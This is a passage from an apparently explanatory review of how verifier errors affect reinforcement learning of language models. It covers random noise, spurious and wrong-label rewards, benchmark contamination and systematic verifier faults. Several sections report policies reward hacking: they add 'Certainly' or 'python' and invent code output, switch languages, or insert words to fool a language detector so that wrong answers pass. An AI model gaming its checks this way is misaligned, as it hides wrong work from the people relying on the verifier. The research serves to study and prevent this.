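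Both judges accepted more than 90% of the code that deserved to pass. The smaller judge had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its acceptances were right. Its precision was roughly 60% to 80%, based on the figures Plesner and colleagues report. This suggests that false positives did the damage, though the low precision could be partly an effect of the poor policy, because precision also falls when a policy writes more wrong code. Each judge had only one run, and the researchers never compared the two on the same answers.

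The policy trained against the smaller judge did much worse than the one trained with 30% whole-grid noise, which peaked at 0.880. A judge's errors depend on what the code looks like, so the policy can learn to write code that the judge wrongly accepts, but it can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

### What "rate, not fate" assumes

Rad and colleagues' equation implies that noise affects only how fast a model learns, but it leaves out several features of actual training.

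This analysis assumes unlimited training time. For any fixed number of training steps, noise lowers the final accuracy, and the slowdown grows with the target accuracy. If the verifier flips 20% of verdicts at random, J is 0.6. According to the equation, raising the policy from 20% to 90% correct then takes about 1.9 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and raising it from 20% to 99% takes about 3.6 times as many. With a perfect verifier, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as wrong answers become rare, so GRPO penalizes the remaining ones more heavily. With false negatives, the verifier keeps rejecting some correct answers, so the standard deviation never gets close to zero and GRPO doesn't apply this extra penalty.

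The result also requires training without a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the policy settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the starting policy. A lower J weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to where it started. In their equations, a certain penalty lets a policy that starts at 20% correct reach only 90% with a perfect verifier. Under the same penalty, however long training continues, the policy settles at about 78% if the verifier flips 20% of verdicts, and at about 29% if the verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones.

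Error rates may also change during training. The equation still holds, but it then gives only the direction at each moment, and a policy that has been improving will start to get worse if J falls below zero. Rates can also differ between prompts. If J is 0.8 on most prompts but −0.2 on some, its average is positive, but training still pushes the policy towards wrong answers on the second group. When rates are constant, developers can also estimate them and correct the rewards, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* does.

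The assumption that errors are independent is probably the least realistic. In the example of repeated training, the policy passed 69% only because the verifier made new errors in each round, but a test suite that misses a certain bug will miss it every time. In controlled experiments on arithmetic, *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* found that systematic false negatives had effects similar to random noise, but systematic false positives could do more damage. Errors in training data also tend to recur, because a wrong answer key stays the same in every pass. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that noisy data clearly lowered performance in its experiments and that existing GRPO variants didn't solve the problem.

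Finally, the policy must already give correct answers some of the time. If p is 0, the equation gives no change for any value of J. In practice, a very small p has much the same effect. A policy that is right 1% of the time produces a correct answer in 8% of groups of eight. If the verifier has a false positive rate of 10%, it accepts at least one wrong answer in more than half of the groups, so most updates on that prompt are noise.

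### Whether more compute closes the gap

If noise only slows learning, developers could make up for a poor verifier with more training compute. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, training the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the verifier's false positive and false negative rates from 0% to 50% and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers per prompt. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model.

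More answers per prompt improved accuracy at every noise level, but the noisy verifiers still produced worse policies than the perfect one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute and verifier quality are not interchangeable.

This conflicts less with the theory than it seems. The theory concerns the number of training steps, while the study varied the number of answers per prompt and stopped after one pass over the data. More answers make each update more precise, but they don't increase J. The study also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and the theory predicts that noise lowers final accuracy under any such penalty. The researchers stopped after one pass because rewards had levelled off well before then at every noise level. A KL penalty would produce this plateau, but very slow improvement late in training could look similar.

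The conclusion also depends on what counts as making up for noise. In an appendix, Mitsuhashi and colleagues extended the range to between 4 and 64 answers per prompt, with equal false positive and false negative rates. The larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 answers than with a perfect verifier and 4 answers, and the smaller model did so even with 40% errors. Using 16 times as many answers could therefore make up for these error rates, but a developer with a perfect verifier could also use 64 answers and would usually still do better.

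To summarise their results for the larger model, the researchers fitted a formula in which f is the false positive rate, m the false negative rate and r the number of answers per prompt:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.508 + 0.565f + 0.577m - 0.936f^2 - 1.052m^2 - 1.978fm + 0.0344\log_2 r$$

In the formula, each doubling of r adds 3.4 percentage points regardless of the noise, because r and the error rates never interact. The formula therefore can't be used to tell whether more answers narrow the gap. It also implies that training with a false positive rate of 30% makes the policy about 8 points better than training with a perfect verifier. If accuracy stays level at first and then drops sharply as noise increases, a quadratic curve would show a hump like this even if noise never helped. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about this optimum because they ran each setting only once.

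### False positives against false negatives

Researchers disagree about which type of random error is worse. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives lower accuracy faster, and they recommend reducing them before adding compute. *TinyV* (2025) reduced false negatives by using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised pass rates in mathematics by up to 10%. False negatives do harm partly because they can leave a group with no accepted answers to learn from. But in Rad and colleagues' experiment, a false positive rate of 70% did more harm than a false negative rate of 70%.

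Both may be right, because the standard deviation σ in the expression J/σ depends on how often the policy is correct. The table shows the advantage gap as a share of its size with a perfect verifier. J is 0.8 in both columns.

| Policy's accuracy | 20% false positives, no false negatives | 20% false negatives, no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 88% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 90% | 88% | 53% |

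When most answers are wrong, the verifier has many chances to accept a wrong one, and these false positives outnumber or dilute the few correct answers it accepts. When most answers are correct, false negatives likewise outnumber or dilute the wrong answers it rejects. False positives therefore do more harm than false negatives when the policy is right less than half the time, and less harm when it is right more than half the time.

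This fits Rad and colleagues' result. Their policy initially solved 12.8% of problems, and at that rate the formula gives a gap more than twice as large with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. The actual gains were 3.2 points with the false negatives and 1.8 points with the false positives. They link the difference to the speed of learning late in training, but that would favor the opposite result. In their equations, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only to 1/t with them.

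Mitsuhashi and colleagues' results are also roughly consistent with this explanation. By their fitted formulas, the smaller model would reach 40% to 53% accuracy with a perfect verifier, depending on the number of answers per prompt. A false positive rate of 30% lowers its accuracy by about 6 points and a false negative rate of 30% lowers it by about 2, contrary to their general conclusion. The larger model would reach 61% to 68%, and the two types of error affect it almost equally, with false negatives very slightly worse. Each setting was run only once, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

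Plesner and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but as they explain in their revised paper, it can't settle the question. For each group of answers, they decided at random whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. Doing only one of these gives every answer the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Doing both reverses the advantages. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how likely either outcome is, so the effect on learning is the same. Pairs of runs with swapped rates still differed by up to 2.6 points, which shows how much single runs can vary by chance.

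Fine-tuning on accepted answers doesn't depend on the policy's accuracy in this way. A verifier with 20% false negatives and no false positives leaves only correct answers in the training data. A verifier with 20% false positives and no false negatives multiplies the odds of a correct answer by five, which takes a policy from 10% correct to 36% in one round.

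## Gains from random and wrong rewards

Coin-flip rewards have a J of 0, so on average they should leave a policy unchanged. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used them to raise a model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 49.4% to about 71%, compared with about 78% for correct rewards. Coin flips therefore produced about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, which suggests that verifier quality may matter much less than the theory implies.

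### Five rewards for one model

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and varied the reward.

| Reward | An answer gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
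| Wrong label | it matches a majority answer that disagrees with the key | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The wrong-label run used only problems where the majority answer disagreed with the answer key. With the random reward, acceptance rates of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1% all eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

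GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which penalizes the answers that got no reward. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalized ones are right too, so rewarding mostly right answers doesn't explain why random rewards worked.

The gains were smaller on AIME, a harder American competition. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and wrong labels each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were published after the model's training data was collected, correct rewards were clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

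Random and wrong rewards mostly didn't help other model families. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models trained on random or wrong rewards gained little or got worse. Any explanation of the gains therefore has to account for how Qwen differs from other models.

### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues now favor an explanation based on clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. Clipping stops GRPO from raising a token's probability further once that probability is 20% above its value at the start of the batch, and from lowering it further once it is 20% below.

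With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability are equally likely, so between the two limits they cancel on average. Clipping removes the upward pushes above the upper limit and the downward pushes below the lower one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never causes a net push down, but it causes a net push up if the probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 faces a net push down as soon as it passes 0.024, so clipping favors what the model already tends to write.

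Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have raised overall accuracy by 10 percentage points, or about half of the actual gain.

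Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by changing how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used it. Making the model open every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was given only to answers without Python. Under the same restriction, the wrong-label reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the only useful habit. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another.

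The evidence that clipping causes the gain is weaker. Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, and none of the runs reproduced the gain within 650 steps. But when they repeated the runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model and found nearly the opposite pattern. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

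Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was about 17 times as large as the clipping correction. Clipping could still matter over many updates, because the unclipped part points in a random direction at each step and mostly cancels over time. A steady bias one seventeenth of its size would accumulate to match it after about 300 updates.

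Experiments with other algorithms suggest that GRPO has a bias, but not a reliably useful one. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, two methods that avoid clipping, and accuracy stayed flat. With GRPO, accuracy rose in one run and fell in another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* reports gains with clipping disabled, but the reward it uses depends on an answer's format and length, so it carries some information that a random reward doesn't.

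### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the gains, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and reached the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. If the model has already memorized the answers, training may only need to make it produce them in the expected form.

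Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, so no model could have memorised them. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards and wrong labels gave small, unstable gains that faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Wu and colleagues argue that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation for the gains on other problems, because a strong model should have gained here too.

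Contamination explains why Qwen gained more than Llama and why the gains shrank on AIME 2025. But the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in more than the chance of memorisation. Its answers are long decimals, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help on the arithmetic test even if the model had memorised nothing.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces memorisation to particular layers of the model. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what it needs to prove.

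Part of the gain may not require training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each question in the model's chat template, the markers that present text as a conversation. Training largely restored the accuracy it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most of them reported starting accuracies well below those from standard evaluations. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when measured properly.

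### Model strength

Chen and colleagues instead explain the gains by how good the model already is. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a perfect verifier would give the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. With coin flips, the loss compared with this ideal has the following mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{loss}) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

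In a group of 16 answers, the variance is 1.0 when 8 are correct and 0.44 when 14 are. This fits the reported observation that training was smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those that started near 50%.

This analysis doesn't explain why accuracy rises. The expected loss of advantage equals the entire advantage that a perfect verifier would have given, so the remaining signal averages zero however strong the model is. The formulas are also symmetric, so a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 should train as smoothly as one with 14.

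The experiments support the role of model strength better than the formulas do. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although Shao and colleagues did get a delayed improvement from it. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

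These results suggest that contamination alone isn't enough to produce a gain, since the smaller Qwen model's training data probably included the test problems too. They don't show that gains can occur without contamination, because the models used to make R1-Distill-Llama-8B also show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### The same answers and rewards, different gains

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided both problems by using synthetic mathematics problems and two versions of one model. The first version was OLMo-2 7B at the end of pretraining, and the second was the same model after training on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The researchers collected answers from each version, assigned them random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of answer source and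 trained version.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of correct answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on what a model can already almost do, which its current accuracy may not show.

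In another experiment, they trained an even later version on prompts that contained no problem to solve. When the prompts were an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the prompts were only random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Random rewards can apparently strengthen a general way of responding, such as writing out the reasoning and putting the answer in the requested form.

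The best runs make such gains look more common than they are. In the second row of the table, the run that reached 80% accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, so the other 15 runs barely improved on average. Developers would also need correct answers to know which run to keep, and choosing it that way would add the information that the rewards lacked.

Clipping, memorisation and strength aren't mutually exclusive explanations, and none of them explains all the results alone. Random updates, with or without a bias from clipping, may sometimes push a model into a better habit, and memorised answers would make the benefit look larger on an old benchmark.

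### Wrong labels that weren't wrong

Unlike random rewards, wrong labels consistently reward particular answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the labels that Shao and colleagues used, which were answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself that had been marked wrong. In a random sample of 20, they found that 8 were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

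Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then removed any supposedly wrong label that a symbolic checker or a GPT-5 judge matched to one of those answers. They found no judging errors in a final sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of these wrong labels. With 10% wrong labels, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean data, and it kept falling as the share grew. At 50%, accuracy on MATH-500 was more than 3 points lower. With only wrong labels, accuracy was 9.8 points lower on average and 9.0 points lower on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500, but Zhu and Kang also used a higher learning rate, so the cleaner labels may not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

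The model trained only on wrong labels beat the starting model on a single attempt, but it did no better than one trained on the format reward. With several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the starting model's. Most or all of the benefit from wrong labels could therefore come from learning the format, and the training may also narrow the range of solutions the model produces.

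Real labeling mistakes also did harm. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. (Kang also works for Bridgewater, so that company's report of damage from noisy data, cited earlier, is probably not independent evidence.)

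### Why a consistent wrong label differs from a random flip

Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers 50% of the time. The table shows the expected advantages in a large group.

| Answer | 40% of verdicts flipped at random | Common wrong answer used as the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.32 | −0.65 |
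| Common wrong answer | −0.08 | +1.53 |
| Other wrong answers | −0.08 | −0.65 |

The random flips still push the model weakly in the right direction, and their mistakes tend to cancel because each pass has new flips. The wrong label repeats the same strong push in the wrong direction on every pass. On this problem J is −0.375, because the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts 37.5% of the wrong ones.

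Wrong labels taken from the model's own errors are especially easy to learn, because the model already gives those answers often. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average reward during training was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones, and the model's answers became less varied. A method that corrects for known error rates didn't consistently help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates. The method assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but the errors in these labels depend on it completely.

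When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. By the reasoning above, labels that the model rarely writes should do less harm, because a group with no matching answers gives no training signal. One possible reason for the drop is that GRPO gives a large weight to a lone accepted answer, which here is an accidental match.

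### What a benchmark gain can show about a verifier

A policy can improve on its starting model even when the reward is uninformative, so comparing its gain with the gain from such a reward better measures how much it learned from the verifier. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Random rewards barely helped the OLMo2 models, so almost all of their gain from correct rewards depended on the verifier being right. *Spurious Rewards* recommends running such comparisons as routine controls, and Gupta and Joshi include them in a longer list of recommended checks, each for a different source of misleading gains.

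| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model with its best prompt and settings | The training only repaired a poor baseline |
| Format reward | The policy learned how to present answers |
| Random reward, in several runs | Training strengthened an existing habit or drifted by chance |
| Problems newer than the model, or newly generated | The policy recalled memorised answers |
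| A second model family | The result depends on one model's peculiarities |
| Accuracy over several attempts | The policy became more consistent but can solve fewer problems |

Few results pass all of these checks. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B tolerates heavy noise, but this result calls for caution because it rests on MATH-500. Given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, that model completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time.

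## Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Many verifier errors depend on what an answer looks like, such as when a judge accepts anything that opens with a certain phrase. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* classes an error as systematic if it depends on some property of the prompt or the answer, known as a trigger. A policy can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to write more or fewer answers with the trigger, so the verifier's error rates can change during training even though the verifier stays the same.

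Training tends to make systematic false negatives rarer and systematic false positives more common, because both changes raise the verifier reward. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy.

### A trigger in one answer out of a hundred

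In the earlier example of repeated fine-tuning on accepted answers, the verifier accepted 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a policy that started at 20% correct passed 99.9% within ten rounds. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers are wrong but contain a phrase that makes the verifier always accept them. The verifier still accepts 10% of the other wrong answers, which make up 79% of the total. Each round multiplies the share of correct answers by 0.9, the share of wrong answers with the phrase by 1, and the share of other wrong answers by 0.1, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

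| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with trigger | Accepted by the verifier | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 27% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 4% | 67% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 90% | 4% | 6% | 87% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.5% | 6% | 90% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 93% | −0.10 |
| 29 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 99% | −0.10 |

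At the start, the trigger only raises the false positive rate from 10% to 11% and lowers J from 0.80 to 0.79. Accuracy then improves for three rounds as the ordinary wrong answers disappear. Almost all the remaining wrong answers use the trigger, so the false positive rate approaches 100% and J turns negative. From then on, accuracy falls while the share of accepted answers keeps rising. If the trigger were ten times as rare, it would still become dominant, only about 22 rounds later.

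The trigger takes over because the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts correct answers. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the ratio of correct answers to trigger answers would stay at 20 to 1 and accuracy would settle at 95%. Accepted answers also keep their proportions in the idealised solution for GRPO described earlier, which *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares to a filter.

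Real training can depart from this filter, so a trigger may spread even when the verifier has no false negatives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse that case for a policy that follows the exact gradient of the verifier reward. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1−q), which falls when q rises fast enough to outweigh the growth in p. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong change at the rate

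$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Each s is the direction to move the model's parameters to make one group of answers more likely. The groups are correct answers (G), wrong answers that the verifier accepts (H) and answers that it rejects (N).

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if rejected answers sound hesitant, correct ones sound fairly confident, and accepted errors sound very confident, training the policy to be more confident favors the accepted errors most. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves as they become more common. The first term can also be negative and large enough to make accepted errors less common.

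Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, answers and verdicts, and it would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding the errors requires another source of information about correctness.

### Faults planted in an arithmetic checker

*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* is the main controlled study of systematic errors. It trains models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct answer is easy to compute, so the researchers could deliberately introduce an error into the verifier and still measure the true reward at every step.

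They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. They then tested each trained model on 500 further problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
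| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
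| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sorted these outcomes into three kinds. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but settles at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. They found that random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, the tolerances and "Certainly" caused plateaus, and "python" caused a collapse.

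"Delay" may understate the effect in some of the OLMo runs. With half of its correct answers rejected at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the error-free run, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap. The difference between random and exploitable false positives is much clearer. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting answers with "python" lowered it by 85.

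The plateaus occurred because the policies learned to get almost every answer accepted. With the tolerances, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then got the same reward, so GRPO had almost no training signal.

A policy can plateau because it solves problems less consistently, even if it is still able to solve them. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" fault solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the model trained without errors. The gap was larger for OLMo, at 82.6% and 96.2%. Some of the improvement in the plateau runs may also have been easy to obtain, since sampling less randomly raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%.

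The same three outcomes appeared across three random seeds and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, but with one, the true reward under a tolerance started to fall slightly after about 200 steps. A plateau may therefore turn into a decline if training continues.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both words guaranteed a reward, so a policy could have added either one to its usual answer. The policies did roughly that with "Certainly", opening with "Certainly!" and then working through the problem, mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote a short program instead and invented its output, because they had no way to run the code. Training had rewarded the whole way of answering that went with the word. For the problem above, one such answer gave −33.05 instead of 79.637.

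The researchers measure this association with what they call conditional advantage. They take a sample of answers, score them with a trusted verifier, and compute each answer's advantage A* from those scores. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average of A* over the answers that contain it:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\right]$$

A positive conditional advantage means answers with the trigger are correct more often than the policy's other answers to the same prompts. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time on every prompt. In a large group, a correct answer then has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has −0.5. If answers with "Certainly" are right 30% of the time, their conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25. If answers with "python" are never right, their conditional advantage is −0.5.

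To test this measure, the researchers collected 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They chose 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one, then trained a separate policy with each phrase as the trigger. They give four examples:

| Trigger phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
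|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in ordinary working |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in ordinary working |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus whether they were common or rare at the start, because the policy picked them up while learning to answer correctly. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were common at the start, but rare ones usually disappeared without doing harm.

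Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency, but they didn't test this product, and it doesn't fit their examples. In the order of the table, the products are −1.7, −0.8, +1.1 and +3.3 percentage points, yet the first and third phrases did harm and the second didn't. Initial frequency seems to determine whether a policy adopts a habit, and conditional advantage whether that habit is harmful.

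How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, the policies learned much more slowly but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the fault, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on a trusted verifier's scores, so it is the same however often the faulty verifier accepts the trigger. A likelier explanation is that the trigger competes with ordinary working. At the start, ordinary working earns a reward only about 20% of the time, so even a trigger that works half the time is rewarded more often. But the trigger is rare, and if ordinary working becomes more than 50% reliable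 before the trigger spreads, the trigger loses this advantage, which can't happen to a trigger that always works.

The effect of a fault can depend on the starting policy. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" fault did no harm because the model never wrote the word. The "Certainly" fault led to a much lower plateau than before. The tolerances caused a collapse instead of a plateau unless they were as narrow as 0.01%, perhaps because this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses taught it nothing.

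Some errors are also hard to trigger. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors usually only delayed training. Ranges near 300 tokens did more harm, probably because a policy trained without verifier errors gave answers of about that length on average.

### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

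The researchers also tested a one-sided tolerance, which accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This verifier makes strictly fewer errors, because every wrong answer it accepts would also pass the two-sided tolerance, and neither verifier rejects correct answers. Its false positive rate can't be higher on any set of answers, and its J can't be lower. Yet the one-sided tolerance produced worse policies, especially for OLMo, where the true reward collapsed instead of levelling off.

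A one-sided tolerance may teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate systematically. Suppose the correct answer is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%. A two-sided verifier accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, so a policy that aims for the correct answer is still rewarded when it misses slightly. If the verifier accepts only the upper half of that range, small misses on the low side earn no reward. The policy then earns more reward by aiming for about 83.6, the middle of the accepted range, even though its answers will almost never be exactly right.

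This is the study's clearest evidence against choosing verifiers by their error rates. In most comparisons of verifiers, a developer could attribute a bad result to measuring the error rates on unsuitable test answers, but here the one-sided verifier would not have looked worse on any set of test answers.

### False negatives that the policies learned to avoid

Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policies could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker, the policies stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before.

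In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first this was nearly all correct answers, which left almost no signal to learn from, but the few it accepted were enough for both models to learn to avoid rejection. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, although after a longer delay than the formula marker had caused.

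A high false negative rate at the start of training can be temporary if the policy occasionally writes an answer the verifier accepts, because the rewards can then reinforce answers of that kind. If the verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the policy could learn nothing about that topic from the rewards.

A real verifier can have both kinds of fault, and the faults can interact. The researchers combined the "Certainly" fault with the rejection of English, which took precedence when both applied. The combination only delayed Qwen, because answering in Chinese also stopped it from writing "Certainly". OLMo kept writing English and collapsed completely, although neither fault had caused a collapse by itself.

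### Alternating with a trusted verifier

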